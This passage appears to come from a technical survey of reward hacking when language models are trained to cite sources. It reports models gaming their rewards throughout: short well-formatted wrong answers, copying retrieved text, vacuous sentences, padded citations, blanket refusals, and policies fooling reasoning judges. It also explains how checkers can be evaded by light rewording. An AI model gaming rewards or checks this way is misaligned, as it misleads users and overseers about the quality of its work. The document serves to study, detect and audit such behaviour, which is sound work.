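When a reward is a plain sum of terms, a policy can make up for a loss on one term with a gain on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, describes a reward that added points for grounding and correctness and subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. The agent earned the grounding points whether or not its answer was correct, so it could trade correctness for grounding.

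Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can happen even if every individual reward is sound. When the rewards have equal weights, a correct answer with no support and a well-supported answer that misses the question can have the same total. The policy then improves whichever score is easier to raise. In their clearest example, mathematics answers received up to one point each for correctness, the right format and an acceptable length. Over five training steps, the average reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which score two points out of three.

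They also trained two models on ASQA and ELI5 with one reward for correctness and one for citations, and compared weighting the two rewards equally with changing their weights during training.

| Model and weights | ASQA correctness | ASQA citations | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 52.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 58.8 | 82.8 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
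| Qwen3-4B, changing weights | 63.9 | 89.6 | 23.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 45.8 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, equal weights | 60.0 | 90.3 | 14.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, changing weights | 66.1 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 77.0 |

Equal weights improved both citation and correctness scores on ASQA. On ELI5, they raised citation scores but lowered correctness, which can happen when rewards are summed because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. For example, the model cited a retrieved passage that named Rob Davies, the person the question asked for, but wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never gave his name.

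The weights shift toward any reward that is lower than the others, unstable or no longer improving. With the ELI5 settings, if correctness averages 0.2 and citations average 0.7, that difference alone gives correctness about 97% of the weight. The citation reward then has little effect until the gap narrows.

Yuan and colleagues present the results as a better balance between the two goals, but that doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score on ELI5 tripled to 65.3. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the passages contained less than a tenth of the key claims for questions from the same dataset. The model may have drawn on its memory, or it may have learned wording that the entailment model accepts too readily, since the tests used the same scores as the training rewards. Each result also comes from a single run, and the ELI5 test had 200 questions.

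Another remedy, proposed in *GDPO* (2026), changes how GRPO calculates advantages by standardising each reward within the group before adding them up. Suppose a group has two answers, and the first scores 0 for both support and correctness. If the second scores 1 for support only, the totals are 0 and 1, which ordinary GRPO standardises to advantages of −1 and +1. If the second scores 1 for both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. GDPO gives the second answer +1 when it is only supported and +2 when it is also correct, so the policy learns more from an answer that is both.

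In the mathematics experiment, training with equal weights gave an average accuracy of 37.5% under ordinary GRPO and 52.5% under GDPO, both below the untrained model's 55.9%. Changing the weights under ordinary GRPO raised accuracy to 60.7%. GDPO's standardisation preserves some information that would otherwise be lost, but it doesn't give correctness more weight than format.

### Someone has to list what matters

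All these rewards need a source of information about what a good answer contains, and each source has gaps. Huang and colleagues used lists of key information that came with their datasets. More than 90% of the claims listed for ELI5 were faithful to the reference answers they came from, but the lists could still miss important points. The policy gets the same reward whether or not it includes an unlisted point.

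An answer key takes less work to produce, but it covers only the final answer. The medical agent's reward can check whether the agent chose the right drug and supported its stated reasons, but not whether it mentioned an important side effect. The team could have used the physicians' lists to check for such omissions, but the lists covered only 800 questions and the team kept them for testing.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues do not need human-written lists because their questions state every fact that the agent must find, which ordinary questions rarely do. Someone who asks how to cross the river while the Harwick bridge is closed probably also wants to know that the ferry stops at 9 pm, but no statement extracted from the question would mention it. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not carry over directly to open-ended training. Still, their 30-billion-parameter agent scored 42.0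 out of 100 on a test of research reports, compared with 39.3 for the agent trained only on correct answers.

Language models can write large numbers of rubrics for open-ended questions, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that a rubric that mainly lists things to include can reward long answers that contain more errors. A coverage score therefore moves part of the problem from the support checker to the person or model that writes the rubric.

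### When a KL penalty fails

In the copying experiments, a KL penalty slowed the policy's shift toward copying but didn't remove the incentive to copy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards a KL penalty can fail completely.

A reward can be modeled as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. How easily a policy can exploit the error depends on how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, errors quickly become rarer as they get larger, but in a heavy-tailed one, very large errors remain common enough for a policy to exploit with almost no penalty.

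Suppose the chance that the starting model writes an answer with an error above t is 1 ÷ t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand raises its average reward by at least about 1, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers gets the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.00001. The reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the penalty is close to zero and the typical answer is no better than before.

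If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

The theorem is therefore a limited concern for citation rewards. An averaged support score can't exceed 1, so no single answer can earn an enormous reward. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.005 allows a gain of at most 0.05. Rewards that add up support scores across sentences or give a bonus for the number of facts have no built-in maximum, but a cap on answer length limits them in practice.

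The theory's reassuring result doesn't apply either, because it assumes that a checker's errors are independent of quality. A checker that accepts vague sentences too easily makes its errors on the answers that tell the reader least. Copying and vagueness can also spread without rare, extreme scores, because the starting model already produces both and a policy can move towards them in small steps that incur little penalty.

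## Changing what earns credit

Copied and empty sentences are still rewarded after adding a correctness term or a KL penalty. Some newer designs remove that reward, make credit depend on how the model responds when its evidence changes, or add new grading criteria during training.

### Which sentences GRPO reinforces

GRPO makes every sentence in an answer more probable whenever the answer as a whole scores above its group's average. To see which sentences benefit, Pham and colleagues took about 150,000 sentences from four untrained models and worked out how GRPO would treat each one if the reward were the share of supported sentences. They call a sentence grounded if it is authored, supported by the passages and not vacuous.

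| Kind of sentence | More probable | Less probable | Unchanged | More probable, as a share of those that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Vacuous | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored, without support | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

GRPO would usually discourage unsupported sentences, but it would treat copied sentences almost exactly like grounded ones. This is partly because it scores whole answers, but also because the reward counts copied and grounded sentences equally. Scoring each sentence separately for support would therefore still reinforce copying. A useful alternative has to change both which sentences earn credit and what it compares.

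### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues make both changes in Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is authored, by the same five-word matching rule as before.
- It isn't vacuous.
- The checker gives a probability p above 0.5 that the passages support it.

A sentence that passes earns

credit = 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5

and any other sentence earns 0. The credit is 0.58 when p is 0.75, 0.85 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the checker is certain.

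The program then pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and calculates each sentence's advantage within that pool, as GRPO does for whole answers. Every word in a sentence receives that sentence's advantage, and the rest of GRPO stays the same.

The next table applies both methods to two answers to the Harwick question, assuming the checker is certain about every supported sentence. Answer 1 has a support score of 1.0, and answer 2 has 0.67.

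| Sentence | Kind | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | | | |
| The bridge at Harwick has closed. | Vacuous | +1 | −1 |
| Engineers closed the Harwick bridge in March 2026 after an inspection found cracks in two steel supports. | Copied | +1 | −1 |
| The council aims to have the crossing back in use in the autumn of 2027, after £4 million of repairs. | Grounded | +1 | +1 |
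| **Answer 2** | | | |
| Cracks in two of its steel supports led engineers to shut the bridge in March 2026. | Grounded | −1 | +1 |
| Until 9 pm, people can cross on a ferry that leaves twice an hour. | Grounded | −1 | +1 |
| Years of heavy lorry traffic caused the cracks. | Without support | −1 | −1 |

Under GRPO, the lorry sentence lowers the advantage of the two good sentences beside it. Deleting it would raise their advantage from −1 to 0, so GRPO rewards the policy for writing less. Under ASC, the same deletion would lower their advantage from 1 to 0.82, because the group's average credit would rise.

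Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence earns credit. But a grounded sentence to which the checker gives a probability of 0.6 earns only 0.26 credit, and training will make the model less likely to write it whenever the group's average credit is higher. ASC therefore still favours claims that are easy for the checker to confirm.

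### Results in 20 settings

The team trained the four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two datasets and three others, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Gemma-4-31B, a language model from another family, checked authored sentences for errors. A different held-out checker counted the supported ones.

At the median, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by 46%. The table shows averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B, and all four trained versions used the same KL penalty. The sentence-level reward gives full credit to every supported sentence, copied or not, and compares it with the other sentences in the group.

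| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| The same, with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence-level reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
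| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate, but the policy trained with it refused four out of five questions. ASC lowered the error rate while the model wrote more. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20 settings and didn't rise significantly in any, so the extra sentences weren't just diluting the errors.

ASC was no more accurate than the simpler sentence-level reward, which had a slightly lower average error rate on the other three models (for example, 4.5% against ASC's 5.4% for Qwen3.5-4B). But ASC produced at least a fifth more supported authored sentences on every model, and less copying.

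Pham and colleagues count a method as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than three percentage points, or if answers shrink below 85% of their original length. By this rule, ASC never took a shortcut, while the other three methods did in 55 of 60 results. Some of those shortcuts were mild. The sentence-level reward increased copying by a median of only 3.8 points, and with a margin of ten points instead of three, the count falls to 29.

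Two people also checked one setting by hand, labelling one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC-trained version for each of 250 ELI5 questions. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a 25% reduction. When Gemma was the judge, the error rate for the same model and dataset fell by 38%, so the automatic figures may overstate the improvement.

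It is less clear whether readers would notice. Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained models', with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. The human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. The difference between 22 and 12 could be due to chance.

### Which parts matter

The team then tested ASC on Qwen3.5-9B with one part removed or replaced at a time. One version scored each whole answer by summing its sentences' credits.

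| Version | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Without the copying test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Without the vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Whole answers compared, not sentences | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Full credit for any p above 0.5 | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

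Only removing the copying test raised the copy share above the untrained model's 28.1%. When GRPO compared whole answers by their total credit, the policy still copied less than before training, but it made more errors. The credit rule therefore seems to be the main thing that reduces copying, while comparing sentences mainly makes the sentences the model writes itself more reliable. A separate calculation supports this: with the same credit, a sentence's advantage correlated with a held-out checker's verdict at 0.07 when GRPO compared answers and 0.21 when it compared sentences.

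The vacuity test mattered most on the specialist questions in ExpertQA, where removing it doubled the error rate from 3.7% to 7.5%.

### What Authored-Sentence Credit leaves open

The copying test only matches words, so light editing can defeat it. For example, "Engineers closed Harwick's bridge in March 2026 when an inspection revealed cracks in two supports" follows passage A almost word for word, but it would earn full credit because the two share no run of five words. The trained policies don't seem to have learned to do this. They wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 settings, and 9.2% of their authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold, compared with 11.3% before training.

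The test also has a drawback when exact wording matters, because training discourages accurate quotations from a contract or a drug label as strongly as invented claims.

Refusals have the same problem because they normally earn no credit. About 85% of the untrained models' refusals were on questions that the passages didn't answer. ASC taught the models to answer most of these questions anyway, but the judge preferred ASC's answer to the refusal only 32.3% of the time. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in those answers contained errors, so the policy was mostly writing supported sentences that didn't answer the question.

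None of the three tests measures relevance. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, a model trained with ASC explained the tax rules and then added a sentence about taking a jackpot as a lump sum or in 30 annual payments. The added sentence is supported, authored and informative, so it earns credit. A sentence that repeats an earlier point in different words would also earn credit, because the formula compares each sentence only with the question and the passages. A filter such as Core could remove repeated claims, but checking relevance would require another judge.

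The largest model had nine billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model. The experiments also don't show how ASC would affect an agent that searches and chooses what to cite.

### Replacing the evidence during training

A sentence can pass all of ASC's tests even if the model wrote it from memory. A training program can reward use of the evidence by changing what the model has read and measuring how it responds.

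*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes what earns credit to counter what it calls tool-call hacking. An agent trained only for valid formatting and correct answers can learn to run searches without relying on the results. After each search, the *Proof-of-Use* agent must write "yes" or "no" to say whether the results are helpful before it reasons further. If they are, it also lists the identifiers of the useful ones.

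The program then changes the results and recalculates the probability of "yes" (q before the change, q′ after). The evidence reward depends on the agent's original verdict.

| Original verdict | Change to the results | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off-topic text replaces every result the agent cited | q − q′ |
| No | Text written to look relevant replaces one result at random | q′ − q |

If the agent was 95% confident that a page about the bridge was helpful and 15% confident after the program replaced the page, the reward is the difference, 0.8, so an agent that always writes "yes" earns nothing. To limit computation, the program tests only one step of each search.

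The full reward is the average of three parts:

R = (citation format + evidence reward + answer reward) ÷ 3

The citation part of the reward gives +1 for each step with valid identifiers and a consistent verdict and −1 for any other step, then averages these scores. The answer part combines correctness with support from the cited evidence, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Support counts more at first, and the weight moves towards correctness as the agent gets more answers right. An agent with valid citations and a perfect answer score gets 0.67 if its verdicts don't depend on the evidence, and 0.93 if it scores 0.8 on the evidence test.

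### What Proof-of-Use achieved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two sets of questions that require several facts, then tested it on seven sets. Its average accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 60.2% for an agent that was trained with the same search tools but rewarded only for format and correctness.

This gap can't be attributed to the evidence test, because the Proof-of-Use agent, unlike the other, also had to judge its results at every step, received a reward for answer support, and started from example searches written by GPT-5. Those examples alone were not enough, since a version trained only to imitate them averaged 41.9%.

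In a comparison between versions of the method, testing two steps of each search instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. Without the support part of the answer reward, training became unstable and often collapsed.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". The comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe these responses as typical but give only one example, so it is unclear how often either agent responded this way.

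The evidence test measures only the agent's verdict, so the agent could learn to recognise relevant text, write the appropriate "yes" or "no", and then answer from memory. The test for "no" verdicts could also make the agent less sceptical of plausible but unreliable pages, because the inserted text only has to look relevant and may be false, and the agent earns the most when that text persuades it.

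The test for "yes" verdicts also encourages surplus citations. Suppose two of five results answer the question and the agent cites one. After the program replaces that result, the other still makes the set helpful, so confidence might fall only from 95% to 90%, for a reward of 0.05. If the agent cites both, confidence might fall to 10%, for a reward of 0.85. Citing all five earns just as much, because the reward doesn't penalise irrelevant identifiers. This incentive follows from the formula, but the reported experiments don't test whether the agent learned to exploit it.

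### Removing the cited text

SelfCite uses a related test without a separate checker. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how the cited text affects the model's own probability of writing a statement. They calculate two quantities, where C is the full set of documents and E is the cited sentences:

necessity = ln P(statement | C) − ln P(statement | C without E)

sufficiency = ln P(statement | E) − ln P(statement | C)

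The reward is their sum, in which the probability given the full documents cancels out:

reward = ln P(statement | E) − ln P(statement | C without E)

Suppose the model would write a statement with probability 0.20 given all the documents, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.16 with only those sentences. Necessity is 2.30, sufficiency is −0.22 and the reward is 2.08. If the model had already memorized the fact, removing the cited sentences would barely change the probability, and the reward would be close to 0.

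The method changes the citations but not the statements. For each statement, the model proposes ten sets of citations, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then used the original and improved versions as training pairs for SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a copy of the starting model.

On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, selecting the best of ten candidates raised the average citation F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5. Training raised it to 77.9 without selection, and combining the two raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o judged the citations, so the improvement was not limited to scores based on the model's own probabilities. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

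### How SelfCite's reward led to longer citations

One of the benchmark's datasets, HotpotQA, shows what happened when the team changed the reward or the training pairs.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten by citation length | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Best of ten by SelfCite reward | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
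| Trained on 2,000 pairs, lengths balanced | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Trained on 2,000 pairs, lengths not balanced | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Trained on 8,000 pairs, lengths balanced | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

The winning citations were slightly longer on average, and a model trained on the unadjusted pairs learned to cite more text instead of better text. Its precision fell by 15 points, and its F1 score ended below the starting model's.

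Chuang and colleagues balanced the pairs by adding random nearby sentences to the losing citations whenever they were shorter than the winning ones, so that length no longer indicated which answer was better. Balancing worked with 2,000 pairs, but with 8,000 the citations grew even longer than without it. They suggest that the model had drifted too far from the answers in its training data, since SimPO does nothing to keep it near its starting point.

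The reward formula favors long citations. Citing another relevant sentence adds evidence to the cited text and removes it from the remaining documents, and both changes raise the reward. A candidate that cited every document would earn a very high reward unless the extra text distracted the model. The team therefore excluded candidates with more than 384 tokens of cited text, unless that text was a single long sentence.

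SelfCite comes closer than Proof-of-Use to measuring whether the model used a source, because it tests the statement itself. But a source can influence a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads passage B and writes that the repairs will cost £4 million a year, passage B is both necessary and sufficient for the mistake. The reward would be high even though the passage doesn't support the sentence, so SelfCite can't replace a support checker.

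Chuang and colleagues suggest using the reward in full reinforcement learning with PPO. If that training also changed the statements, the reward would strongly favour copying, because an exact quotation is easy to reproduce with its source and almost impossible to predict without it. SelfCite avoids this because the two answers in each pair contain the same statements.

### Writing new criteria during training

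All these rules are fixed before training, so their designers have to anticipate each shortcut. Shao and colleagues instead had a language model add criteria to DR Tulu's rubrics as training progressed.

For each question, a model reads search results and writes a permanent rubric. At every training step, DR Tulu writes eight reports. GPT-4.1 reads them with their search histories and the existing criteria, then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. A positive criterion might reward a useful finding that only some reports included, and a negative one describes a fault. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision.

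GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The rubric score is

score = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ sum of positive weights

Negative criteria have negative weights. If four positive criteria each have a weight of 1 and the criterion against copying has a weight of −1, a report that meets three of the positive ones scores 0.75. If it also copies, it scores 0.5.

After scoring, the program discards any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same grade. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their grades and keeps the top five. The copying criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible, if four of the eight reports copy, and 0.33 if only one does.

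This works while only some of the eight reports copy. Once all of them do, they all score the same on the criterion, and the program drops it. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to write it again, because its instructions exclude faults that every report shares. Even if the criterion stayed, an equal penalty for every report would cancel out under GRPO. The method can therefore discourage a new shortcut if GPT-4.1 detects it early, but it cannot reverse one that has become universal. The program also drops the criterion when no report copies, so GPT-4.1 would have to detect the problem again if it returned.

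### Evidence for evolving rubrics

The researchers demonstrated a negative criterion on a different fault, irrelevant Python code. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers contained such code. With evolving rubrics, new criteria penalised the code, and it became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric. The fixed rubric's only criterion was to mention the first paper on retrieval-augmented generation, so almost any relevant addition would have improved that rubric.

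Shao and colleagues isolated the benefit of the added criteria better in a larger experiment. They trained DR Tulu with and without these criteria, keeping the permanent search-based rubrics in both runs. Removing the added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training continued. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably came from other parts of the training, including the permanent rubrics.

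Basing the permanent rubrics on search results also helped. An early version of the model averaged 54.7. After 500 training steps from there, it averaged 56.7 with search-based rubrics, 55.6 with rubrics a model wrote from memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions. Search made the criteria more specific, with about 56% naming a particular fact the report should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory. A policy can satisfy a request to "discuss benchmarks" with a passing mention, but it has to find the right information to name two particular benchmarks.

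The method doesn't depend on a stronger model to write and apply the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both, the average score reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did.

These experiments show that updating the rubrics improves overall report quality, but they are only indirect evidence that it prevents citation gaming, because they didn't measure how much the policy copied or whether its citations became more honest. The new criteria can target only the faults that GPT-4.1 detects, and a single judge still applies them. Shao and colleagues warn that a policy may learn that judge's particular preferences, and found that the models with the highest training reward did not always score best on the benchmarks.

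## Auditing a trained model with held-out checkers and people

A training reward can rise whether a model is improving or gaming the reward, so a developer needs other evidence to tell which. An audit compares the trained model with the model it started from, using checkers and readers that had no influence on training.

### The procedure

1. Save the starting model as the baseline, and set aside questions that played no part in training. Include some that the sources can't answer.
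2. Give both models the same questions, passages, instructions and length limit. If they run their own searches, store every page they retrieve so that readers can later see the same text.
3. Score both sets of answers with at least two held-out checkers, from different model families than the training checker.
4. Measure copying, vacuous sentences, refusals, length, citations per claim and coverage, after deciding how large a change would count as a problem.
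5. Have judges compare whole answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Have people read a sample of statements from both models against the cited sources.

The audit needs the starting model as a baseline because models already copy, pad and refuse before they are trained on the citation reward. A copy share of 40% would be alarming if the starting model's was 10%, but not if it was 39%.

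Checkers from other families are less likely to share the training checker's quirks, but they aren't fully independent of it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with judges that reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained against these judges also fooled the "gold" judge meant to evaluate the results, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A checker can also change during an audit. Naboulsi's judge, which relied on live web searches, got worse at confirming real works partway through data collection. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled statements with every batch would expose such a change.

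### What each measure shows

| Measure | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Support under held-out checkers | Gains that depend on the training checker's own errors | Errors the checkers share, and omissions |
| Copy share | Word-for-word copying | Light rewording, and whether a quotation was useful |
| Share of vacuous sentences | Sentences that restate the question | Repeated or irrelevant facts |
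| Refusal rate | Declining to answer | Long answers that never commit |
| Words and claims per answer | Padding, or dropping risky claims | Whether the lost or added claims mattered |
| Citations per claim and distinct sources | Surplus and repeated citations | Whether the sources are relevant or reliable |
| Coverage of listed points | Omissions | Points that nobody listed |
| Blind comparison of answers | Answers that score well but serve readers worse | Errors the judge can't detect |
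| People reading the sources | Misreadings and unsuitable sources | Rare failures, and errors too subtle for the time allowed |

Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own. If answers get shorter, the model may have become more concise, but if coverage falls too, it is leaving things out. When the model refuses a question, an auditor also has to check whether the passages contained an answer. Across the 20 settings that Pham and colleagues tested, the passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the questions that the copy-penalty models refused, compared with about 15% of those that the untrained models refused.

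The blind comparisons show why a higher support score isn't enough. Two language models, Gemma and Mistral, chose between answers from a trained model and its starting model. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means the judge had no overall preference. Coverage is measured on the three datasets with reference answers.

| Training | Training reward | Win rate, Gemma | Win rate, Mistral | Coverage |
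|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | | | 45.0% |
| Share of supported sentences, KL penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| The same, with a copy penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence-level reward | 92.2% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 90.6% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 46.8% |

The method with the highest reward produced answers that both judges liked less than the untrained models'.

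A judge that favours quotations or long answers could hide the behaviour an audit is meant to detect. Pham and colleagues therefore tested three sets of judging instructions on answers from the untrained models before comparing any trained ones. With the instructions they chose, Gemma preferred a copied sentence to a paraphrase with the same content 47.2% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. It preferred an answer padded with a repeated point in 15.5% of pairs, and an intact answer to one with a planted error in 99.3%. With the same instructions, Mistral preferred the copied version 62.9% of the time. Each judge judged every pair in both orders, and an answer won only if the judge chose it both times.

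### The over-optimisation curve

When a policy trains against an imperfect reward, its true quality often rises, levels off and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies.

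They defined d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β isn't the strength of a KL penalty). Picking the best of N answers gave a slightly different curve:

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

The researchers chose the second formula based on results with N up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for N up to 60,000.

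The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α ÷ β − 1)

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the best policy has a d of about 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 and a gain of 1.8. The gain falls to 1.1 at a divergence of 80 and to zero at 148. Under this formula, whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

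The developer can use held-out scores to decide when to stop training. They save the model at regular intervals, score each version on the same held-out questions, and stop when the held-out score has fallen over several checks while the reward is still rising. They then keep the version with the highest held-out score and give it a final test on fresh questions, because picking the best of many noisy scores favours versions that scored well by chance.

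Fitting the formula to early results can suggest where the peak will be, but a small change in β moves the predicted peak a lot. If β were 0.35 instead of 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from a divergence of 20 to 41. It's safer to keep measuring as training continues. In the weak-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score on the outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had fallen by step 450.

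The choice of held-out score matters even more for citations. A sentence copied from its source is supported by it, so a policy that learns to copy can keep improving on every support checker, and the held-out support score may never fall. In the plain GRPO experiment, support improved under a held-out checker too, even as the answers lost much of their content. A stopping rule should therefore track coverage or blind preference as well as support.

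Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent the decline.

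The amount of useful optimisation against a reward model grows only slowly with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3 units. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It applies to reward models that learn from preferences, so it doesn't give a limit for a ready-made entailment model.

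### How many statements to read

If a share f of a model's statements are unsupported, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5%, reading 59 statements gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With f at 1%, it takes 299.

By the same formula, if readers find no failures in 100 statements, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 3%, the value of f for which (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. For n statements with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n. A developer who spot-checks 20 statements and finds no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

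These figures hold only if readers catch every failure. If they miss a third of the failures, the chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of statements in a sample of 59 drops from 95% to 86%, and they would have to read 89 statements to bring the chance back to 95%.

They also assume that the statements are independent, but errors cluster because a model that misreads a passage may repeat the mistake throughout an answer. If statements from the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, reading 100 statements, ten from each of ten answers, is only about as informative as reading 36 from separate answers. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem in their human check by taking one sentence per answer.

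Comparing two models requires reading far more statements than detecting a problem in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, auditors need to read about 430 statements from each model.

### Which statements to read

A random sample contains few examples of a rare shortcut. Such a shortcut raises the reward, so an auditor is more likely to find it by also reading statements from the highest-scoring answers.

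Suppose a trained model has written 10,000 statements, and 20% of the 1,000 in its highest-reward answers fail, compared with 2% of the other 9,000. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 statements from the highest-reward answers, of which about four would fail. Reading 100 from each group instead would turn up about 20 failures in the first and two in the second, enough to see what the failures have in common.

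The raw failure rate in that sample, 22 out of 200, or 11%, is much too high because the sample favours bad statements. To correct it, each statement gets a weight equal to the number of statements it represents, which is 10 in the first group and 90 in the second:

(20 × 10 + 2 × 90) ÷ 10,000 = 3.8%

With an averaged reward, most of a trained policy's answers may score the maximum, so the auditor can't single out a high-reward group. The auditor can instead read more of the statements that the training checker accepted and a held-out checker rejected, or more of the answers whose reward rose most over the baseline's answer to the same question.

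The sample still needs some statements that every checker accepted and some that every checker rejected. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test for research agents that use images as well as text, includes an audit of items its evaluator had accepted. As the paper notes, such an audit can't estimate how many good items the evaluator rejected. In a citation reward, those rejections discourage accurate paraphrase.

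### Correcting a checker with a human sample

A checker can score every statement but makes systematic errors, while people make better judgements but can read only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts with the checker's average over all the statements and adds the average difference between people and the checker on a random sample:

estimate = checker's average on all statements + average of (human label − checker's label) on the sample

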